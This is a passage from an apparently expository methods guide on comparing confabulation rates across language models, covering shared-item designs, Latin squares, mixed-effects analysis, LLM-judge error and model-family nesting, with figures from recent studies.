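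This only works if the session is fresh. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends using an API, because chat websites may add memories of earlier conversations or a user's saved instructions. He also warns that a researcher's own software may store a reply and return it when the same request is repeated. Ten repeats would then produce ten copies of one reply, making the model look perfectly consistent.

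### What shared items save

Dasu and colleagues' impossible coding requests, on which differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, show how much a crossed design saves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the difference between two models on one shared item:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is large when both models tend to fail on the same items. In Dasu and colleagues' data, a single model's outcomes had a variance of about 0.211, excluding differences between models, and 0.084 of that came from the difficulty of the request, which all the models shared. With shared items, that 0.084 is the covariance, so the variance of the difference is 0.211 + 0.211 − 2 × 0.084, or about 0.253. With different items for each model, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 0.422.

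| | Shared items | Different items for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Items per model for a margin of ±10 points | 97 | 162 |
| Items to write for two models | 97 | 324 |
| Replies to mark | 194 | 324 |
| Items per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference | 199 | 331 |

Sharing the items cuts the number of replies by 40% and the number of items to write by 70%. The last row is included because, with a margin of ±10 points, a true difference of 10 points will be statistically significant only about half the time.

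Like the earlier margins for the same requests, these numbers are approximate because they assume independent items and apply one average to every pair of models. Pairing helps less when one of the models rarely fails. On 185 shared programming tasks, *CodeAssay* (2026) found GPT-4o 11.9 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with a margin of ±4.9 points. If each model had received its own tasks, the margin would have been only slightly wider, at about ±5.1 points, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed only two tasks, so the two models had almost no failures in common.

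The effect can be much larger when prompts vary a lot in difficulty. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, gave 79 models the same 80 prompts and calculated two reliability coefficients for 58 of them. The coefficient was 0.57 for comparing models with one another and 0.25 for taking a model's score at face value. On the usual definitions, about three-quarters of the error in a model's own score came from how hard those 80 prompts happened to be, and that part cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

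Researchers can use this advantage only if they keep the result for every item. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that two overall averages are not enough to recover it. Suppose model A confabulates on 30 of 100 shared items and model B on 20. If B's 20 errors are all on items that A also got wrong, the models differ on ten items and B does better on all ten. *McNemar's test* uses only the items where two models differ and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. Here the probability is 0.002. If the models never fail on the same item, they differ on 50 items, split 30 to 20, and the probability is 0.2. The averages are the same in both cases, but the evidence that B is better is strong in the first and weak in the second.

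The researcher also has to decide how many times to send each item to each model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) derives the best number of repeats for estimating one model's score:

*R* = √[(within-item variance × cost of a new item) / (between-item variance × cost of a reply)].

For the median of the 16 coding models in that study, the within-item variance was about a third of the between-item variance. If writing and checking a new item costs ten times as much as a reply, the formula gives about two repeats per item, and if it costs a hundred times as much, about six. The exact number isn't critical, because precision changes little near the optimum. More repeats are worthwhile when comparing two models, because much of the between-item variance cancels. Even two or three repeats let the researcher separate chance variation in the replies from real disagreement between models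 about an item.

### When the order still matters

**Several items in one conversation.** A model that has just admitted it knows nothing about an invented novel may be warier when the next question is about an invented medicine. A washout is impossible here, since the model receives the whole of the earlier exchange along with each new question. Unless the researcher is interested in long conversations, she should start a new session for every item. If she does need them together, she can vary their order with a *Williams square*, an arrangement in which each item comes directly after every other item equally often. For items 1 to 4, it has four orders:

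| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Every item appears once in each position, and each of the twelve possible ordered pairs of neighbours occurs once. The square balances only the effect of the immediately preceding item. That is often adequate for a drug that wears off, but the full text from three questions earlier is still in the model's context.

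The same method works for a list inside a single prompt. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 psychotherapy cases, choosing from a list of ten therapeutic approaches. Models can favour an option because of its place in a list, so the researchers used a Williams square to produce ten orders of the approaches. They ran each order three times on every case, for 450 requests per model. The models did not need rotating because each worked in a separate session. All 16 received the same ten orders, so a preference for the first option could not come from one model having seen a different list.

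Unlike items, human raters remember earlier answers, so the order of answers can affect their ratings. A mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one, and a rater who has just read a correct answer will more easily spot a mistake in the next. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers rated answers from ten chatbots to 62 questions against expert answers. They did not see which chatbot had written each answer, and a Latin square varied the order between raters so that no chatbot always came first or last.

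The way the answers were collected weakens this design. Each volunteer personally put all 62 questions to all ten chatbots, and the names were removed only afterwards, so a volunteer could have remembered or recognised some of the answers. Volunteers may also have rated different replies to the same question, so if one gave a chatbot lower marks than another did, the reason could be a stricter rater or a worse reply. Having one team collect the answers and several other people rate the same copies would solve both problems.

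Having every rater mark every chatbot's answer to every question can take too much time. Each of these volunteers spent about 60 hours on the study. A less demanding design would divide the questions into ten lists and the raters into ten groups, and rotate the chatbots so that each group rates a different one on each list. Each rater would still see every question and every chatbot, but would mark 62 answers instead of 620 and would never read two answers to the same question. However, each answer would get only about five ratings instead of 47.

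If model A answers all its questions on Monday and model B on Thursday, the difference between their results includes the effect of anything that changed in between, such as search results or server load. The researcher can address this by *interleaving* the requests. She puts the items in random order, sends the first item to every model within a few minutes, with the order of the models also random, and then moves on to the second item. A change that affects all the models equally then cancels out of the comparison.

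Interleaving does not cancel the effect of an update to only one model. Lin cites a study that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. Researchers can best protect against this by requesting a dated version where the developer offers one, as Vega-Barbas and colleagues did, and recording the time of every reply. If a model changes halfway, the items before and after the change are two random halves of the set, so the researcher can compare the model's results on them.

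Recording the times also helps to explain missing replies. Vega-Barbas and colleagues failed to get 40 of their 7,200 replies, 38 of them from one model. The gaps all fell within one stretch of the sequence, which suggested a temporary fault at the provider and not a problem with particular cases. They did not request these replies again later, because the new ones would have come from a different period. Missing replies are more worrying when some items are more likely to cause them than others. If a model tends to time out on hard questions, leaving those questions out will make it look better than it is, so the researcher should also compare the models on only the items that all of them answered.

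Broken replies can distort results more than missing ones. Another 78 of the replies that Vega-Barbas and colleagues received were unusable, for example because they repeated a single character or were in the wrong language. Their software had accepted anything that wasn't empty. They removed these replies, about 1% of the total, using rules that ignored which model had written them and how they scored, and the unexplained variance fell by more than 90%. In a test of confabulation, the researcher has to decide in advance whether such a reply counts as an abstention, an error or neither, because the choice affects the rates.

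### A Latin square, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models and also measure how much their confabulation rates depend on wording. She takes the balanced set of questions about novels, medicines, court cases and packages, but uses 12 questions instead of 10 for each combination of topic, answerability and familiarity. She divides the resulting 192 questions at random into four lists of 48, with three questions from each combination in every list, and then writes four wordings.

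| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | What can you tell me about *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*? |
| Routine work | Write a plot summary of *The Ferryman's Arithmetic* for our internal catalogue. |
| False premise | My book group loved *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*. How does it end? |
| Permission | What can you tell me about *The Ferryman's Arithmetic*? It's fine to say that you don't know. |

The third wording has a false premise only when the novel is invented, so the answerable items, which use the same wording with real novels, act as controls.

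A *Latin square* assigns the wordings to the lists so that each wording appears once in every row and once in every column. The percentages below are made-up confabulation rates for one model on the invented items.

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 1 | Neutral, 35% | Routine, 50% | False premise, 65% | Permission, 20% |
| Rotation 2 | Routine, 45% | False premise, 60% | Permission, 25% | Neutral, 40% |
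| Rotation 3 | False premise, 55% | Permission, 20% | Neutral, 45% | Routine, 50% |
| Rotation 4 | Permission, 15% | Neutral, 40% | Routine, 55% | False premise, 60% |

If she runs only the first rotation, she will find a rate of 35% with the neutral wording and 65% with the false premise, and may conclude that the premise adds 30 points. But the neutral wording was paired with list 1 and the false premise with list 3, which is 10 points harder. With only 24 invented items in each list, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, however carefully she balanced the lists. Over all four rotations, each wording appears once with each list. The average rates are 40% for neutral, 50% for routine work, 60% for the false premise and 20% for permission, so the false premise adds 20 points over the neutral wording.

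A single rotation still gives a fair comparison of the two models' overall rates if both models get the same one, but it is less informative about where they differ. If model B confabulates on 80% of list 3 and otherwise matches model A, B may be unusually sensitive to false premises, or it may be weak on the items in that list. The other rotations distinguish these explanations by giving B the same items in the other wordings, and other items with the false premise. Running rotation 1 on A and rotation 2 on B would be the worst choice, because two identical models would then appear to differ by 5 points on false premises only because the false premises were on different lists.

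After the fourth rotation, each model has received every item in every wording, in 768 requests. This is a fully crossed design run in four balanced batches. For a short test, sending all the requests in random order would be easier. If the test takes several days, the researcher can run one rotation a day, so that each day includes every item once and every wording equally often. A problem with the service on one day then affects all four wordings alike. If the money runs out after two rotations, she still has two complete sets of replies on the same 192 items. The square matters more with human participants, because each person can answer a question only once without remembering it and so gets only one rotation.

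### Analysing the replies

The simplest analysis needs no special software. For each item, the researcher averages the scores of model A's replies over the four wordings, does the same for model B, and subtracts. The mean of the 192 differences gives the overall gap between the models, and its standard error gives the margin of error. Averaging first prevents her from counting four replies to one item as four separate items. She can measure the effect of a wording in the same way, by subtracting within each item.

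A *mixed-effects model* answers these questions together and copes better with missing replies. It treats the models and wordings as fixed effects and the items as random effects. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) describes it as the method language researchers adopted to avoid the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. For this test, the model could be

log-odds of a false answer = baseline + model + wording + (model × wording) + item + (item × model) + (item × wording).

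In R's lme4 package, the formula is `wrong ~ model * wording + (1 + model + wording | item)`. The part before the bracket covers the fixed effects, including the interaction between model and wording, which is any tendency of a wording to affect one model more than the other. An analysis that omits the interaction can't detect this. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier study of languages that only added up separate effects. Its own analysis of seven multilingual models included interactions, and the one between model and benchmark accounted for 46% of the variance on reasoning tasks, more than the differences between models did.

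The four wordings should be fixed effects because the researcher chose them for their differences. Messing treats wordings as a random sample only if they share the same task, answer format and scoring. Giving the model permission to say "I don't know" arguably changes the task.

The bracket contains the random effects. The 1 is a *random intercept*, which lets some items be harder than others for every model. The terms after it are *random slopes*, which let the gap between the models and the effect of a wording vary from item to item. Leaving out the slope for the model amounts to assuming that A's advantage over B is the same on every item, apart from chance. Four replies to an item then count as four independent pieces of evidence about the gap, even though they may largely reflect one quirk of that item, so the margin of error is too narrow.

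In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how assigned personas affect the code that models write, this assumption changed a conclusion. The planned analysis covered 12 tasks and had only random intercepts. When a second analysis allowed for replies to the same task being related, one interaction effect on code correctness was no longer significant (*p* = 0.116), although two other interactions were significant. Twelve tasks are too few for either analysis to be very reliable. Lin advises adding random slopes whenever a condition varies within items and the software can fit them. If it can't, the researcher can return to the differences for each item, which don't require this assumption.

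The outcome is yes or no, so the formula uses *log-odds*. The odds are the chance of a false answer divided by the chance of any other reply. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a statistical model of this kind for whether a maths problem is solved, with random effects for the language model, the language, the problem template, and the combination of model and language. Log-odds keep the predicted rates between 0% and 100%, but they can change what counts as an interaction. Here is a made-up example.

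| | Neutral | False premise | Increase in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5.4 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 20 | 2.25 |

The false premise affects B more when measured in percentage points, but A more when measured in odds. Both calculations are correct, but a paper that reports only that "model A was significantly more sensitive to false premises" could mislead a reader who wants to know how many extra false answers to expect. The researcher should also convert the statistical model's estimates back into percentages and report those.

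An interaction that reverses the order of two models, like the one in Jung and Gonen's results on invented terms, does not depend on the scale in this way. A higher percentage always means higher odds, so switching from percentages to odds cannot undo the reversal.

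## How much depends on the judge that marks the answers?

Every analysis so far starts with a judge marking each reply as one or zero. If the judge is more lenient with one family than with another, it can produce a ranking where no real difference exists, even if the questions are balanced and the wordings rotated.

### Four ways to mark an answer

*Exact match* compares a reply with a reference answer, character by character. It takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it works only when the right answer has one short form. Wang and colleagues used it to check whether models could restore a scientific term that had been replaced with a wrong one. They had also tried scoring similarity of meaning, but plausible answers that reversed the facts scored above 0.85.

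People can mark any kind of reply, but they are slow. Two postgraduates took about ten hours to mark ten HalluHard replies to research questions, which contained about 120 claims, because they had to read the cited papers first. Even so, they agreed on only 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

A language model with a reference answer is much faster. Dasu and colleagues, for instance, gave their judge a note explaining what is wrong with each impossible coding request. The judge then doesn't have to identify the problem itself, although it may be biased towards the verdict the note implies.

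When no reference answer exists, the judge has to look for evidence. The HalluHard judge, GPT-5-mini, extracts the claims from a reply and runs up to five rounds of web searches for each one. It opens full pages and PDFs to check the cited source. SAFE, an older method, reads only search-result snippets, and Fan and colleagues found that it sometimes rejected true claims because the supporting passage was further down the page.

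### How judge error creates or hides a ranking

A judge can miss a confabulation or flag a sound reply. Its *sensitivity* is the share of confabulations it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of sound replies it passes. The measured rate is then

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, all the measured rates are biased but the models stay in the right order. The gaps between them shrink to (sensitivity + specificity − 1) times their true size. The bias can still be large relative to the true rate when confabulation is rare. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, a model that confabulates on 2% of questions gets a measured rate of 6.7%, and most of that is false alarms.

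Error that differs between models is more harmful. The judge in these made-up cases never flags a sound reply, but it misses some confabulations.

| Case | True rates, A and B | Share missed, A and B | Measured rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error for both | 20%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 16%, 24% |
| False gap | 20%, 20% | 10%, 30% | 18%, 14% |
| Hidden gap | 21%, 27% | 10%, 30% | 18.9%, 18.9% |
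| Reversed order | 20%, 24% | 10%, 30% | 18%, 16.8% |

In the second case, two equally reliable models appear 4 points apart. With 1,000 questions, that difference will be statistically significant more often than not, and with 10,000 it almost always will be.

In a study by Dasu and colleagues, two reasoning models from MiniMax sometimes used up their whole output allowance on deliberation and returned no answer. The judge saw these empty replies next to a note saying that the task was impossible, and it often marked them as refusals, which are the right response to such a request. No other family in the study produced empty replies, so the mistake would have made only MiniMax's models look better. The researchers added a rule that counts such replies as failures. The rule affected only 33 of 6,137 replies, but it raised MiniMax-M3's rate by about 5 points compared with judging only its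 finished replies.

The marking instructions can also affect model families differently, even when the judge follows them perfectly. Dasu and colleagues count a reply as a confabulation if it warns that a package may not exist but writes the code anyway. Such replies made up 29% of the three best models' confabulations but only 4% of the two oldest models'. Counting them as refusals would have lowered the best models' confabulation rates by about 8 percentage points and the oldest models' by 3 or 4.

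### Why more questions do not help

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much judges differ in how they treat particular models. Anand tested 14 models with three prompt set-ups each, giving 42 *systems*. Nine judges scored the systems' replies three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three tests of general chat quality (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand chose because its items separated systems well.

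Anand uses generalizability theory, as Messing did for wordings, and adds the judge as a source of variance. For *n* items, *j* judges and *r* repeats, the error variance of a system's score, for the purpose of comparing it with others, is

σ²(system × item)/*n* + σ²(system × judge)/*j* + σ²(system × item × judge)/(*nj*) + σ²(residual)/(*njr*).

The second term is the *system-by-judge variance*, the extent to which particular judges favour particular systems. Like the wording term in the earlier formula, it does not contain *n*, because a judge that likes one system's style likes it on every item. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient therefore cannot rise above

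σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)].

Anand calculated this ceiling for six current judges, and again after adding a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of one of the original six, served by another route. The table also gives the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional standard, with 30 items.

| Item set | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed |
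|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

On MT-Bench, with all nine judges included in the calculation, the smallest difference that a single judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. Anand's variances imply that it would never fall below about 0.47, however many items were used. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than 0.54 points, and their median was 0.17.

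Changing the marking instructions helped more than adding judges. Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for some subjects. On matched data, the number of judges needed then fell from 18 to 3.

These scores measure general quality, which is more a matter of taste than checkable facts such as who relieved General MacArthur, so judges may disagree less about facts. In *Between the Commits* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently marked replies from coding sessions and found at least one inaccuracy in 23.0% and 21.6% of them, respectively. But when models are close, even small differences in how lenient judges are towards particular models (system-by-judge variance) matter. If that leniency has a standard deviation of 2 points of confabulation rate, a comparison of two models by one judge has a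 margin of error of ±5.5 points, even with unlimited questions. With four judges, the margin is ±2.8 points.

Using human markers does not solve the problem. On a set of news summaries, the system-by-judge variance, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Adding judges does not remove an error they all share. On the same summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' verdict rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

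### Marking one answer or comparing two

A judge can also compare two answers side by side and pick the better one. Anand tested 12 systems this way, comparing each with the same GPT-4o mini replies, using four judges and both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1. But the design also introduced a position effect, in which a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first. For one system the difference was 25 points, so the judge has to see every pair in both orders.

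The ReFACT results suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues took answers from a science forum, planted errors in them and had people check the results. They then asked nine models whether a single answer contained an error and, in a separate test, which of two answers did. They report *F1*, which combines the share of errors a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.67 on single answers and 0.53 on pairs. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 60% (guessing would give 50%). F1 was lower on pairs for eight of the nine models, although three of the nine had slightly higher accuracy on pairs.

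The two findings are compatible, because Anand measured whether judges agree with one another, while Wang and colleagues measured whether they are right. Four judges can all prefer the better-written answer and miss its false sentence. ReFACT's judges had no reference answer and no search, and the version published in March 2026 tests no models newer than GPT-4o and others of similar age. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) provides more encouraging but indirect evidence. Human majorities agreed with its judge about which of two replies strayed further from the prompt in 85% of pairs, and about which was less logical in all of them. However, the judge was a small Llama model, and the comparison tested how it ranked replies, not whether it could find a planted factual error.

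A more basic drawback of side-by-side comparison is that it does not measure the confabulation rate. It can show which of two replies is worse, but not whether both, one or neither is false.

### What the published validations can rule out

Researchers usually defend a judge by comparing it with human labels on a sample. Dasu and colleagues report 94% agreement on 138 replies. For HalluHard, agreement on whether the source supported the claim was 87.9%, based on the ten replies and roughly 120 claims that the postgraduates marked.

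The first figure does not prove that the first judge is better, because that judge had a note containing the answer, while the HalluHard judge had to find and interpret a paper. The two humans disagreed on that task 7.5% of the time. The human labels were also produced differently. One person labelled the 138 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. If the other labels stayed the same, this step could have raised agreement but not lowered it.

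High overall agreement can also hide many missed errors when errors are rare. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human majority on 228 of 240 labelling decisions, or 95%, yet missed 11 of the 23 labels the majority had applied. Dasu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of error separately. Their judge missed 3 of 45 confabulations, or 7%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 18%.

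That interval covers all 17 models together. Each model contributed about eight replies to the sample, two or three of them confabulations. If the judge caught all three from some model, it could still be missing up to 63% of that model's confabulations, at 95% confidence. The sample can rule out a generally poor judge, but it can't rule out the worked example's miss rates of 10% and 30% for any pair of families.

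HalluHard's check is weaker on this point. Its ten replies cannot cover all 17 model configurations in the ranking, and they all came from one of the four subjects. With 12 claims per reply and an assumed correlation of 0.2 within a reply, the 120 claims carry about as much information as 37 independent ones, so the margin of error on the 87.9% is about ±10 points. In a second check, one person reviewed the judge's decisions on 100 legal claims and agreed with 86% of them on content.

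Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one real article because the reply gave its last page as 644 and the publisher gave 645. A model family that usually gives page ranges offers such a judge more to reject than one that cites only author and year, although Fan and colleagues did not test for this. Without search, GPT-5.2 with reasoning led Claude Opus 4.5 by 6 points on average. That is about half the rate at which the judge disagreed with humans on content. If those disagreements tended to favour one model, they could account for the lead.

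### Remedies and their costs

Using judges from several families multiplies the cost of marking unless each judge marks fewer items. With a budget of 120 judgements per system on MT-Bench, Anand's best allocation was to have four judges each mark the same 30 items once. Anand's open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them. The judges should therefore come from different makers, because models from one maker may share a bias that their agreement hides.

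In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven makers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. Averaging scores across the seven makers ranked the calls reliably on ten measures but gave reliable score levels on only five. A panel of judges may likewise be better at ranking two models by confabulation rate than at measuring either rate. Detailed instructions did not remove the need for a panel, since the makers' models agreed least on the measure with the most explicit rule. That rule was to count names, dates and sums and divide by the length of the text.

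Researchers can hide which model wrote a reply with very little effort by removing model names and any sentence in which a model introduces itself. The benefit may be small, since judges' preference for their own output accounted for less than 5% of the system-by-judge variance in Anand's data. Judges can still see the length of a reply, which explained 13% to 17% of the differences between systems on the three public item sets.

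Human labels from every family are the most informative remedy, but they take the most work. If a judge misses 10% of one family's confabulations and 30% of another's, a researcher needs about 62 confabulations from each family to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a fifth of replies are confabulations, the researcher must label about 310 randomly chosen replies per family to find that many. At the postgraduates' pace of five minutes per claim, labelling two families would take about 50 hours.

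A researcher could save time by labelling mostly replies that the judge has flagged, but this can inflate the agreement between her labels and the judge's. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-written policy scenarios, therefore reports agreement separately for 100 randomly drawn responses. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), on how models respond to pushy users, also sets a good example by printing human and machine counts for each vendor. For three of its labels, the machine count was never more than two above the highest human count, but with ten transcripts from Anthropic, a difference of two is 20 percentage points.

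With such labels, the researcher can correct the rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from human labels and uses them to undo the judge's bias. Solving the earlier equation for the true rate gives

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the worked example, 18% divided by 0.9 and 14% divided by 0.7 both give 20%, so the false gap disappears. But this correction requires a separate sensitivity for each model. If the researcher pools the labels and uses a sensitivity of 80% for both, she gets 22.5% and 17.5%, and the false gap grows from 4 points to 5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can point to the wrong model with high apparent confidence, and gives a real example from MMLU-Pro.

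Correction also widens the margin of error, because the judge's error rates are estimates. With 62 labelled confabulations per family, the corrected difference in the example has a margin of at least ±3.7 points, however many replies the judge marks. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), with GPT-4o mini judging Gemini 2.5 Pro, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. The corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should, but they were 27 to 30 points wide on average.

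A researcher without enough labels can still calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between models to overturn her result. If she measures confabulation rates of 18% for model A and 14% for model B, the difference disappears if the judge misses 10% of A's confabulations and 30% of B's. Readers can then compare those miss rates with the results of any validation of the judge.

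## When does a difference between models show a difference between families?

In a study by Aledhari and colleagues, 47 volunteers judged how far ten chatbots' answers departed from expert ones, on a scale from 0% (no departure) to 100%. Claude scored 47% and ChatGPT 80%. The study included only one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general follow experts more closely than OpenAI's.

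When a test includes only one model from a family, no analysis can separate the effect of the family from the effect of the model. Aledhari and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for the chatbot, the question and the volunteer. They could not have added a term for the family, even with more questions or volunteers.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and DeepSeek V3.2 in two modes. It appropriately limits its conclusions to these models. The main conclusion is that every family made a certain kind of error, not that one family made fewer such errors than another.

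### Models nested in families

Each model belongs to one family, so statisticians say that models are *nested* in families. A model's score then has these parts:

score = mean + family + model within family + item + interactions + residual

The *family* part is how far a family's typical member lies above or below the overall average. The *model within family* part is how far one member departs from its own family's average. If a researcher tests *m* models from each of two families on the same items, the variance of the difference between the family averages is at least

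2σ²(model within family)/*m*.

This formula does not include the number of items or repeats, so only testing more members of each family can reduce this part of the error.

Three or four models per family allow only a crude conclusion. Suppose all three models from one family confabulate less than all three from another. If the families did not differ and the six models fell in random order, a split that clean, in either direction, would still happen one time in ten. With four models per family, it would happen one time in 35. Both figures are too low because models in the same family are not independent. Developers often build a new version from the last one or train a small model on a large one's output.

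The models chosen from each family also need to match in size, release date, reasoning setting and access to tools. Otherwise one family's average may be better only because the researcher picked its newest and largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models, so a researcher has to match these models on price or place in the product line instead.

The spread within a family matters only when a claim extends to models that were not tested, such as the next release. A researcher who has tested all three Claude 4.5 models, and is making a claim about just those three, can report their average with a margin of error that accounts only for the choice of test items.

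### 35 models and 172 billion tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, Kamiwaza AI, March 2026) tested 35 open-weight models from six developers, enough to attempt a comparison of families. The models processed 172 billion tokens (words and word fragments), more than 99% of which were the documents and questions they had to read.

Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. No language model wrote the text. Because the database contains every fact, software can mark the answers without a judge. Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to combine several. A third group covers things that appear nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document leaves out. The *fabrication rate* is the error rate on this third group.

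All 35 models answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received 128,000, and 11 also received 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures, from 0 to 1. The rates below are each model's lowest across temperatures and hardware, so rates in ordinary use are likely to be higher.

At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, with a median of about 25%. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time at 8B, 50% at 70B and 27% at 405B, so larger models did not always fabricate less. Z.ai's four GLM models had rates of 1%, 3%, 7% and 16%. Roig concludes that family matters more than size, and that resistance to fabrication comes mostly from training.

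Temperature mattered much less. Settings above zero gave the lower fabrication rate in only 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware. But some models were more likely to get stuck repeating themselves at zero. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.6% of replies at a temperature of 0 and in 0.05% at 1.

### Does family matter more than size?

The published rates support Roig's claim. At 32,000 tokens, family alone accounts for about 64% of the variance in the 35 best-case rates, size alone (the logarithm of each model's published parameter count) for about 41%, and the two together for about 73%. Adding family to size therefore explains about 32 percentage points more of the variance, while adding size to family explains about 9 more.

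But size could also explain about half of what family explains. All the GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models in the study have more than 100 billion parameters, while the largest Granite model has 32 billion, so these data can't show whether a small GLM model would also resist fabrication. Only Qwen and Llama have models across the whole range of sizes.

| Size | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 3B to 4B | Qwen3 4B: 57%; its 2507 version: 25% | Llama 3.2 3B: 42% |
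| 7B to 8B | Qwen3 8B: 27%; Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B: 46% | Llama 3.1 8B: 40% |
| 70B to 80B | Qwen 2.5 72B: 21%; Qwen3 Next 80B: 7% | Llama 3.3 70B: 42%; Llama 3.1 70B: 50% |
| 405B to 480B | Qwen3 Coder 480B: 12% | Llama 3.1 405B: 27% |

Qwen does better in the two larger groups whichever models are compared, but in the two smaller groups the order depends on which Qwen model represents the family. The fairest single comparison is between Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which came out within a few months of each other in 2024. The gap between them is 28 points.

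Reasoning may account for some of the difference between families. GLM and MiniMax models can reason before they answer and the Llama 3 models have no such mode, but Roig does not report the reasoning settings.

In the same data, the rates of models within a family have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. With that spread, and ignoring all error from the items, a comparison of two families has these 95% margins.

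| Models per family | If the spread is known in advance | If the tested models are the only guide to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±32 points | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 | ±18 points | ±26 points |
| 4 | ±16 points | ±20 points |
| 8 | ±11 points | ±12 points |

The average gap between GLM and Llama, 33 points, is large enough to indicate a difference between the families despite the variation among models within each, but most published gaps between families are too small to do so. Matching the models on size would reduce that variation and narrow the margins of error, though by how much depends on the families.

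A family's average also depends on which of its models are tested. Qwen models made up 16 of the 35 entries, and one was a compressed copy of another. Only half of the Qwen entries fall between 20% and 27%, the range in which Roig describes the family as clustering, and the others range from 7% to 57%.

Document length is the more serious problem for the claim. These are the average fabrication rates of the eleven models tested at all three lengths.

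| Family | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM (2 models) | 12% | 12% | 58% |
| Qwen (7 models) | 23% | 25% | 31% |
| Llama (2 models) | 36% | 46% | 48% |

GLM goes from the lowest average fabrication rate of any family on shorter documents to the highest at 200,000 tokens. This is mainly because GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%, though GLM 4.7 also reached 47%. Averages over only two models are weak evidence about the GLM family in general, but they show that its lower fabrication rate was limited to shorter documents.

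### The spread inside GPT and Claude

Hallucination rates also vary widely within the best-known families. On HalluHard, which tests models in conversations that require citations, Fan and colleagues found average rates from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The three Claude 4.5 models ranged from 79.5% for Haiku to 60.0% for Opus. Either family can therefore look better, depending on which models are compared. Opus's rate was 25 points lower than GPT-5-nano's, but GPT-5.2's was 26 points lower than Haiku's.

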